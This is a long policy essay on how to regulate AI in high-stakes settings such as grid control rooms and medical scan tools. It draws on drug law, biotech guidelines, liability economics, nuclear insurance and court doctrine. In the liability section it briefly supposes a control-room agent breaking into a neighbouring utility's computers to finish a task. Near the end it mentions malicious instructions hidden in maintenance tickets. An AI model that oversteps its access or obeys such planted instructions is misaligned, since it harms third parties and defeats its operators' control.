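In the autumn of 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of an antibacterial drug. The S. E. Massengill Company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, and federal law did not require safety tests. The FDA could seize the medicine only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

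Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. Published studies had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys, and a simple animal test would have revealed the danger. A stronger drug bill had been before Congress since 1933, but it stalled mainly for lack of votes rather than lack of knowledge, and it gained enough support only after the deaths.

The 1938 act is also evidence against the first premise. It required the maker of any new drug, not just one containing diethylene glycol, to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, and it harmed thousands of children in countries that had allowed it. Nobody writing the 1938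 act had that hazard in mind. Kelsey was partly lucky, since her early worries included nerve damage in adults, but the law gave her grounds to keep asking for evidence of safety.

### Laboratory rules written before any harm

Safety rules for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, came before anyone had been hurt. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued guidelines. They banned some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories like those used for the most dangerous germs.

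The guidelines hindered some research and favored a method that fell outside their strictest category. In 1978 a Harvard team wanted to clone the human insulin gene but had no laboratory with the strictest level of containment. It flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, but rat DNA had contaminated the experiment. A rival group working with the company Genentech made its genes chemically, which the guidelines restricted less, and produced human insulin in bacteria that year.

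NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments within a few years. Its evidence for doing so included a study in which government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely became infected. The pause and the strict rules had given researchers time to measure the risk.

It is harder to say whether the precautions prevented anything. Parson notes that the episode can be read as responsible risk management or as "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky". The later experiments make luck a less convincing explanation, though they couldn't test every organism. The danger was more likely small from the start, in which case the rules slowed research for a few years and provided some confidence.

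The recombinant DNA guidelines are still the best counterexample to the fourth premise, because they proved too strict and yet did little lasting damage. But NIH had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It could attach the guidelines to research grants, whereas a company that sells control-room agents doesn't need a federal grant and has customers waiting for its product. NIH could also amend the guidelines without an act of Congress, and the scientists were a small group who mostly knew one another.

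### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union tried to write rules for high-stakes AI before most of the harm had occurred. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and sets duties for companies with "high-risk" systems, including risk management, testing and human oversight. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act states them in general terms, and companies were supposed to find the practical detail in technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty.

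The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the EU's AI law by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

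In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, citing the unfinished standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI for critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. A control-room agent would therefore probably get 16 extra months, and a head-scan tool one extra year.

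This supports part of the first premise. Lawmakers can name a duty without a test, but companies then don't know what will satisfy it. Still, the lack of a test was avoidable. The standards bodies had three years, and they did eventually adopt a faster process. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) approved an "exceptional and temporary" measure that lets them skip the final vote on a standard if an earlier consultation goes well. They would address any comments from that consultation in the next version, so the first may contain known flaws.

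Speed also makes it more important to know who is writing the standards, since these will determine in practice what many of the duties require. That question is still open, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows. On 27 November, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed.

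Under the July regulation, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design, which brings in all the duties. Vendors therefore have a reason to get their products onto the market by November 2027 and then avoid significant improvements. Each month of delay lets more systems qualify for this exemption, so the law itself creates some of the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

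Europe has also extended its rules to cover a hazard the original drafters left out. The 2024 Act did not specifically ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Such tools spread after the Act passed, and the July regulation prohibits them from 2 December 2026. That was fairly quick for a legislature, but the ban did not protect the victims of the previous two years.

The postponement has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups are urging European leaders to back full enforcement. Raposo is right that a later date doesn't improve a badly designed duty. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, the EU will have the same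 problem with more AI in use.

### When rules are better than lawsuits

If a government waits to write safety rules, people who are harmed can still sue. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

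Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the second and third conditions into a formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Society would want the firm to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

But a firm with assets *y*, and a chance *q* of being sued, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

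The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm takes too little care if *q* is below 1 or if its assets are smaller than the harm.

For a grid failure, the size of the vendor's assets matters most. The vendor in the first section has $10 million in assets and a controller that could cause $5 billion of damage. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of a blackout from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $25 million a year to society. It would save the vendor at most $50,000 a year in expected damages, so a vendor that cares only about its own costs would spend no more than that.

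Making the utility responsible for its vendor would help, because the utility is much richer. But the California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in potential liability for wildfires. Many victims of a blackout also have nobody to sue. New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that the utility Con Edison was not liable to a tenant who fell on dark stairs in his building during the 1977 blackout, because his landlord bought the power for that part of the building.

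The maker of a tool that misreads a scan can probably afford to compensate one patient, but it may never have to. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2% of cases of medical negligence led to a malpractice claim. Suppose better testing would cost the maker $2 million a year and prevent ten missed bleeds, each causing $1 million of harm. The testing would prevent $10 million of harm, but with a 2% chance of a lawsuit over each missed bleed, it would reduce the maker's expected damages by only $200,000, so the maker would not pay for it.

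*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes one remedy, dividing the damages by the chance of a lawsuit. If that chance is 2%, $1 million in damages would become $50 million for each patient who wins. A maker with $10 million in assets couldn't pay that, so correcting for the low chance of a lawsuit would bring back the problem of makers who can't pay the damages they owe.

| Condition | Grid failure | Misread scan |
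| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows more about the risk | The utility knows its grid and the developer knows its model; a regulator could combine the two | The maker knows the tool; a regulator could compare results across hospitals |
| Whether the firm can pay | Often not, which strongly favours a rule | Usually, for one patient |
| Whether it will face a lawsuit | Everyone notices a blackout, but the law limits who can recover | Rarely, which strongly favours a rule |
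| Cost of running the system | Rules cost money every year, lawsuits only after a blackout | Reviewing a few products costs less than suing over thousands of scans |

The first condition is the best argument for liability. A regulator that can't see each firm's circumstances has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest firms and too lenient for the most dangerous. Shavell's basic model assumes that firms know their own risks, which is doubtful for a new kind of AI. He shows that liability does even worse when firms underestimate the danger.

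The fourth condition is less clear. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But those costs arise only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect safe firms too.

Both cases therefore need some advance rule, but the rule doesn't have to replace liability. Shavell found that using the two together is generally best, because the regulator can set a lower minimum and rely on the threat of lawsuits to push riskier firms above it. This combination suits the scan tool, especially if hospitals had to record the AI's output so that a patient could prove it was wrong. It works badly for a grid vendor that has almost nothing to lose in a lawsuit.

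### The case for waiting

The Trump administration has made the most influential case for waiting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes a consistent policy of removing obstacles so that the United States wins the AI race, particularly against China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation".

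The argument about lost benefits is serious for high-stakes systems. People tend to blame regulators when a tool injures an identifiable patient, but not when a rule keeps a good tool out of a hospital that has no radiologist at night, because nobody knows which patients the tool would have saved. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious.

Supporters of waiting also worry that rules protect large companies from new rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Whatever Anthropic's motives, fixed costs favour big firms. A safety file that costs $2 million a year takes 0.04% of revenue at a company earning $5 billion and 20% at one earning $10 million.

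Exempting small firms, as the FRONTIER Act does, would often be a mistake for high-stakes systems. A small vendor can't pay for the damage from a blackout, so an exemption would remove the rule where lawsuits work worst. It would be better for the government to pay part of a small firm's testing costs.

The third argument is that early rules target the wrong hazard. Lawyers and technologists writing in the Washington Examiner say of the AI Kill Switch Act that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". They think the switch would create new dangers for infrastructure without addressing the ones its supporters fear. But they want regulation to cover testing, security and resilience, which automated systems have needed for decades. Their objection is therefore to this bill, and if anything it supports writing a different one now.

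Waiting would also let Congress learn from the states. CSIS found that California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required a kill switch, while none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York would. Lawmakers in California and New York added mandatory outside evaluation to their bills and then removed it, while Illinois kept it. These results mostly show which requirements can survive opposition from companies and others, and the states would need years of incident data to learn which ones prevent accidents.

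### The case for acting

Part of the case for acting has come from inside the administration. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said officials were considering a process so that such models are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The June order that followed made the process voluntary. No test could prove a model safe from rare failures, as Hassett's standard would require, but his remark shows how quickly one new capability can change the view of a government that prefers to wait.

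California's governor commissioned a report on frontier AI after vetoing the 2024 bill. The report, published in June 2025, warned of "potentially irreversible harms" and of a limited period in which to set up effective governance. Parson argues more bluntly that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, society can either intervene earlier or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine". He accepts that early intervention means controlling some things too tightly, so he says the controls must be easy to loosen.

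Some regulatory mistakes can be corrected later, but others can't. If a regulator wrongly delays an AI grid agent, the utility can install it a year later. If the regulator wrongly allows it and a blackout kills people, no later decision or payment will bring them back. A study of New York City linked about 90 extra deaths to the 2003 blackout, many of them from illnesses that the power cut probably made worse. The families of those who died would have struggled to prove in court that the blackout was responsible.

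Delay can also cause irreversible harm, which weakens the argument for caution. For example, a patient can die of an unnoticed bleed while a tool that could have detected it waits for approval. The risk of irreversible harm therefore favours caution only where the present method works reasonably well, such as in a control room with trained operators.

A regulator can also act early without predicting how the AI will fail. It can require utilities to keep their manual controls, and staff who can use them, knowing only that they might one day have to return to manual operation. This is close to Collingridge's own answer to his dilemma, which was to make decisions that people can still reverse instead of trying to forecast a technology's effects.

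## Forms of rule for hazards not yet understood

A regulator can order a utility to keep its manual controls without knowing how an AI will fail. Rules about the AI itself are harder to write without that knowledge, and how well they protect against unknown hazards depends largely on their form. A rule can specify equipment, set a required result, or make a company study its own risks.

### One requirement in three forms

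Suppose a utility wants an AI to balance load on its part of the grid. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so the AI signals generators and batteries to raise or lower their output. A regulator could write the safety requirement in any of these forms.

| Form | Possible wording |
| --- | --- |
| Prescriptive rule, which says which design or measure to use | "Every command from the AI must pass through a separate device that blocks any change of more than 50 megawatts a minute." |
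| Performance rule, which sets a result and leaves the means open | "With the AI in control, the mismatch between supply and demand must not stay outside the area's limit for more than 30 minutes in a row." |
| Management rule, which makes an organisation analyse its own risks, plan for them and keep records | "The utility must identify how the AI could unbalance the grid, write a plan for each case, rehearse the plans every year, and revise them after any near miss." |

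NERC already enforces a rule very close to the performance version. Its balancing standard gives each area 30 minutes to return to within its limit, whether a person or a program does the balancing.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) bases the choice of form of rule on whether the regulator can measure the result and how similar the regulated firms are. A performance rule suits a result that is easy to measure, while a prescriptive rule suits similar firms that all need the same remedy. A management rule suits cases where firms differ a lot and the result is hard to measure.

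Load balancing partly fits each of these descriptions. Meters record the everyday mismatch every few seconds, so a performance rule works well for that. Every utility could use the same kind of limiter, but the limit should be a percentage of the area's load, because 50 megawatts a minute would be wrong for most of them. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves more than 150,000 megawatts on a hot afternoon, while some balancing areas serve a few hundred. The risk that the AI starts a regional blackout is too small to measure and differs from one grid to the next, so only a management rule fits it.

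### The record of each form

Prescriptive rules are effective when one cheap remedy works everywhere. NHTSA has required new cars to have a third brake light, mounted high at the back, since the 1986 model year. In 1998 the agency estimated that this very cheap part was preventing about 4% of rear-end crashes, a small but lasting benefit.

These rules fail when the danger lies outside the equipment they describe. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. A government inspector had visited a month earlier, but Lord Cullen's inquiry found the inspections superficial. Britain then moved from detailed offshore rules towards safety cases. An inspector could likewise approve a balancing AI's limiter without finding out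 that the night shift doesn't know when the AI is in control.

*Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, discusses how a performance rule depends on the agency's ability to specify and measure good performance. New Zealand's building law of 1991 required walls to keep water out and let builders choose how. Many builders put untreated timber behind cladding that trapped moisture, and the damage often stayed hidden for years. In 2009 the accounting firm PwC estimated the cost at about NZ$11 billion. Inspectors couldn't see a future leak when they approved a house. The 30-minute limit has a similar weakness, because an AI could meet it every day for ten years and still fail in the first severe ice storm.

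The evidence on management rules is mixed. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories elsewhere. She found that the requirement had cut toxic releases by nearly 30%, but that the effect was no longer measurable after about six years. The factories may have made the easy improvements by then, or planning may have become routine paperwork.

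American pipeline companies have had to run programs of this kind since the early 2000s. In September 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the company had based its program on wrong records, which listed the pipe as seamless when it had a defective welded seam. State and federal auditors had missed the problem. In 2015 the NTSB reported that corrosion and weld failures had stayed rare under such programs, but it found no evidence that the programs had reduced gas-transmission incidents overall in the areas they covered.

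Regulators also struggle to say what a good plan looks like. Coglianese and Lazer point to the ambiguity of "good management", and California's law on frontier models shows the problem. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that xAI complies with that law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices cursorily. The state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

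The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) compares pipeline and offshore rules in several countries. The National Academies note that regulators there tend to combine management rules with narrower rules aimed at particular risks, and warn that these rules' effect on catastrophes is difficult to demonstrate. If a rule halves the rate of a blackout that would otherwise happen once in 50 years, the most likely result over 20 years is no blackout, with or without the rule.

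A sensible rule for the balancing AI would therefore combine a limiter set to a share of the area's load, the 30-minute limit and a yearly risk analysis. To check the analysis, an inspector could pick a fault that the utility had left out and run it in the control-room simulator, which would reveal more than reading the written analysis.

### Devices for revising a rule

Any rule written now will probably contain some wrong numbers, so Congress also has to decide who corrects them and when.

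A law can let an agency update its definitions. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June, before introducing the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have the head of the federal AI testing centre recommend changes to key definitions every year, starting by January 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the commerce secretary could issue rules on which changes to a model count as substantial. The AI Kill Switch Act is stronger because it requires yearly revision by rule, whereas a recommendation has no effect unless someone acts on it. However, the Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the 16 federal rules it studied took about four years on average.

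The effect of a fixed numerical threshold can change over time if nobody revises it. Banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, and the threshold would be over $75,000 today if it had kept pace with prices. Banks now file about 20 million reports a year. A statute can prevent some of this by tying its thresholds to a changing measure such as prices or a grid's load. It can also require the agency to publish its reasons each year it leaves a definition unchanged, along with any requests from companies to change it.

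A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it. This keeps outdated rules from surviving through neglect, but it can also end useful ones. In July 2023 Congress let security standards for about 3,200 high-risk chemical facilities expire after Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick renewal, and it had not restored them more than two years later. Letting only the details of a rule expire would be safer. If the regulator missed its deadline for reviewing the limiter's setting, the utility would still need a limiter but would have to justify its own setting.

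A regulator can widen a permission as evidence accumulates, as the FAA did with twin-engine airliners. From 1953, American rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport because piston engines often failed, and the limit remained for decades after jets replaced piston engines. The FAA began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft and airlines with a good enough record. Its guideline was at most about one engine shutdown per 20,000 engine hours for 120 minutes, and one per 50,000 for 180.

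A regulator could double the control-room agent's 100-megawatt limit after 30,000 orders without a dangerous one, which would take 83 days at 360 orders a day. By the rule of three, that record supports a rate of dangerous orders below one in 10,000. The regulator should have a deadline for deciding, say 60 days, so that a utility that has met the published test doesn't wait for years. A dangerous order should cut the limit automatically, before the utility can argue for an exception.

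In a sandbox, a regulator waives some rules while a company tests its product under supervision. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies seek waivers of federal rules for two years at a time, for up to ten years in total, which is long enough for an experiment to become a permanent exemption. Most of the evidence for sandboxes is about business outcomes. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms admitted to Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards, but this doesn't show whether their customers were safer. A better version would allow one test period, require the results to be published, and then make the regulator either change the rule for everyone or end the waiver.

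Congress can also tie duties to a system's measured capability. For example, a utility might have to keep a second operator on duty once its agent can complete a ten-step switching procedure unaided in 90% of tests. The vendor would then have a reason to want a low score, so someone else should run the test, and the regulator should treat an untested model as capable. Under a related provision of the Great American AI Act, auditors might have to file a supplemental report when unexpected capabilities cast doubt on an earlier finding.

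### Liability and insurance in place of detailed rules

The National Academies' framework includes a fourth form of rule, which simply requires a firm to avoid the final harm. A presentation by Coglianese gives the example "Avoid a transportation accident". Liability also requires firms to avoid the harm and makes them pay if it occurs, without anyone having to name the hazard.

The Trump administration prefers to hold AI developers liable for their systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents and remedy the harm, but did not specify the consequences (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push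 Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Existing law may not support this policy. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, so if the control-room agent broke into a neighbouring utility's computers to finish a switching task, a prosecutor would need to find a person who meant it to do that. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil has warned that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Eastland adds that few precedents establish how careful developers must be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the business using the model.

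One of two proposals that would fill part of the gap is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. It would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc says developers' liability would depend on whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A court would therefore have to decide which limits were reasonable, and regulators find much the same question hard to answer in advance.

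Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House draft of October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard known as strict liability. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator has thought of, because they must pay for an accident however careful they were.

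A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm and rule out the defence that the AI model acted unexpectedly. But it excludes models built for a single task in a constrained setting, which would probably exempt the voltage controller. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), the bill also exempts deployers. A utility that gave an agent too much authority would therefore pay nothing under the bill, even though the utility is best placed to limit that authority.

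Strict liability still can't make a firm pay more than it has. The small grid vendor described earlier would gain only $50,000 a year from a precaution worth $25 million a year to society. If the law required the vendor to carry $1 billion of insurance, the precaution would cut the insurer's expected payments by $5 million a year, because it halves the 1% yearly chance of a blackout. If insurers can verify the precaution, competition should lead them to pass on most of that saving through lower premiums. The vendor's incentive would then be about 100 times larger, though still only a fifth of what it should be.

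Compulsory insurance also depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover. If none will insure grid agents, the requirement is in effect a ban on them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers including WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies.

Nuclear power was also a poorly understood hazard in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool paid for by the industry. Each large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount,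 and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed.

The system worked for the largest American nuclear accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers started paying evacuated families within days, and claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. But the United States has never had an accident as expensive as Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 would cost about $190 billion, almost 12 times the American cap. Japan had no cap, but the plant's owner couldn't pay and the government had to rescue it. Removing the American cap would therefore improve incentives only up to the point where owners run out of money.

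Nobody knows how much the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap is worth to the nuclear industry. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued it at about $22 million a year per reactor, but in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. An insurer of AI agents would have even less evidence to work from. Congress intended the act as temporary help for a young industry. It passed the act in 1957 for ten years and has kept extending it, most recently to 2065.

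A similar pool for AI could raise far more money than one vendor has, but only if members can pay what they promise. If fifty firms each promised $100 million, the pledges would total $5 billion, but the pool could collect far less if most of the firms had assets of $10 million. Members would therefore need to prove in advance that they have the funds. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, also considers no-fault schemes, which pay victims without deciding who was to blame. These schemes compensate people faster, but give firms little reason to be careful unless riskier firms contribute more.

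Federal nuclear regulators have written detailed safety rules for as long as the Price-Anderson Act has been in force. Liability and insurance are a useful addition to rules for AI in high-stakes systems, but the nuclear case does not support replacing rules with them.

### Who should write the rules

Sector regulators understand failures in their own fields, such as blackouts for FERC and missed diagnoses for the FDA, but neither agency has many people who can examine a frontier model. If a dozen agencies each hired their own team, they would compete for the same specialists and test the same few models a dozen times.

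A central office could do that testing once. The Great American AI Act would move the federal AI testing centre out of NIST, let it write binding rules and authorise $100 million a year for it, compared with the $10 million Congress allowed its predecessor in 2024. Bullock argues that Congress should start now, because the government can't build such expertise within months of a crisis. But he notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, and this is a good reason not to give one department all the power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, Anthropic's draft would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, so FERC couldn't act if the secretary didn't want to.

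Licensed private verifiers could hire faster than a government, and some bills rely on them to audit frontier developers. They would have a conflict of interest in writing the standards, because the companies they audit are also their customers. Illinois's audit law has developers pay their own auditors and gives the state no explicit power to write rules for those auditors. Bullock expects the law to produce a race to the bottom. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the checking itself at first and hand work to approved private firms only as a healthy market develops.

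Industry bodies have the most practical knowledge and the clearest conflict of interest. At NERC, which sets reliability standards for the power grid, members must approve each standard by a two-thirds majority. FERC, the federal regulator, can reject a standard or order NERC to write one, but can't write its own. After a cold spell in February 2011 caused blackouts in Texas, FERC and NERC staff recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, but such preparation remained mostly voluntary. In February 2021 another freeze cut off power to millions of Texans, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The first mandatory cold-weather standards didn't take effect until April 2023.

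The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation. Reactor owners founded it months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors grade every plant, and the industry's insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. Owners had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have shut down all of them. AI developers may not feel the same pressure, because if one company has an accident, its customers can move to competitors.

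For high-stakes systems, the best arrangement is probably for sector regulators to write the rules for each use and a Commerce office to test the underlying models and share its results. Industry bodies could draft the technical tests, as long as the regulator can write its own when a draft is late or weak, a power FERC lacks today.

All of this needs staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had about 2,800 employees for fewer than 100 reactors, and recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Similar fees would let an AI office grow with the number of systems it oversees, without waiting for Congress each year. Pay is harder to fix, because most federal employees on the General Schedule can't earn more than about $200,000, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. An AI office would probably need an exemption like the one financial regulators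 have.

### What the courts allow

An agency with enough staff can still lack the legal authority to act. Federal reliability law covers "users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage grid. FERC might argue that a company whose model sends switching orders is a user. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would decide this without deferring to FERC, and they could easily conclude that Congress meant only the companies that put power on the lines or take it off.

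Courts are even stricter when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political significance. Under the major-questions doctrine, the agency must then show that Congress clearly authorized the action. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't use a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. Earlier that year, the Court blocked the workplace safety agency's rule requiring vaccination or weekly testing for about 84 million workers. A FERC limit on what utilities let AI agents do would probably survive, because grid reliability is FERC's ordinary work. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a Commerce rule that relied on an old trade or defence law to license every frontier model.

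Agencies also lost such cases under the older, more generous approach. In 1996 the Agriculture Department limited salmonella in ground beef, and a Texas processor, Supreme Beef, failed the tests three times. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the department couldn't close the plant, because the statute covered only insanitary conditions inside the plant and the bacteria might have arrived with the meat. A utility could make a similar argument if its AI failed after an update from the developer.

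Congress can prevent many of these disputes by delegating explicitly. In *Loper Bright* the Court accepted that a statute may expressly let an agency define a term, or may leave it some discretion with a word like "appropriate". A bill could therefore provide that FERC "shall define by rule, and may revise each year" which AI agents the bill covers. Bullock makes a similar point about the Great American AI Act, which is unclear about what happens when an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate. Its sponsors could rely on Commerce's general rulemaking power, but a court might not accept that.

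FERC can also reach developers indirectly under its existing powers. In 2016 it ordered NERC to write a standard on vendors, and since October 2020 utilities have had to plan for security risks from their vendors, including how they will learn of a vendor's security incidents. A similar standard could require utilities to buy AI only under contracts that require developers to notify them of updates. A developer would have no duty to FERC, but it would lose utility customers if it refused those terms.

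### One national rule or a federal floor

States have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI, and the White House wants to stop them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many in the industry also want to avoid a patchwork of laws, and that Trump officials see preempting state laws as a way to help innovation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act's sponsors also gave the need for uniformity as one of their reasons.

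The case for a single national rule is strongest for model training. A developer can't easily train one version for Ohio and another for Oregon, so it builds to the strictest state's requirements. Californians then in effect decide what Ohioans can use. Also, only the federal government has the staff and secret intelligence to judge threats to national security.

The other side wants Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for a "strong floor" in their September letter calling for binding federal standards. They urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Part of their case is that three states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has passed none, so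 a preemption law could replace existing state rules with federal ones that an administration might not enforce.

The patchwork of state laws is less of a burden for frontier developers than 50 separate sets of rules would be. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical. California requires companies to report incidents within 15 days and the other two states within 72 hours, so a company can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The burden would become serious if states imposed incompatible requirements, which could happen as more of them pass laws.

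Preemption has also divided both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act is much narrower: for three years it would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not general laws or rules on the use of AI. Public Citizen still calls it a "disastrous proposal" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, and the conservative Representative Chip Roy calls preemption a "non-starter". Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would preempt some state rules but let states give greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

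Bullock supports most of the Great American AI Act's federal rules but thinks its preemption of state laws would make the act harmful overall. He worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI may be far more dangerous than it is now. The three-year limit partly addresses this concern, since states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing, but three years is a long time given how fast AI is changing.

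American law already contains several compromises between federal and state control. The federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of reactors. The Clean Air Act lets California seek permission to set stricter emission standards for cars, which other states may copy, so manufacturers face at most two sets of rules. This arrangement depends on politics in Washington, and in 2025 Congress revoked three of California's permissions. States may act to protect the electric grid's reliability as long as they don't contradict NERC's standards, and New York may set stricter ones.

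The grid's arrangement suits most high-stakes uses of AI, because local conditions matter and a utility can adjust an agent's limits in one state without retraining the model. Congress could combine it with a single national rule for training and testing frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption of that kind once a strong federal system exists, as long as people harmed by AI could still sue under state law.

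The boundary between development and use would still cause lawsuits. Under the Great American AI Act, a state could probably limit a control-room agent to 100 megawatts, because that rule concerns how a utility uses the agent. If the state instead required utilities to use only models that ignore malicious instructions hidden in maintenance tickets, the rule would apply to utilities, but a developer might have to change how it trains the model to meet it. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in 2012 when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Congress could protect the state's rule by stating in the statute that a state may decide which AI its utilities can buy.
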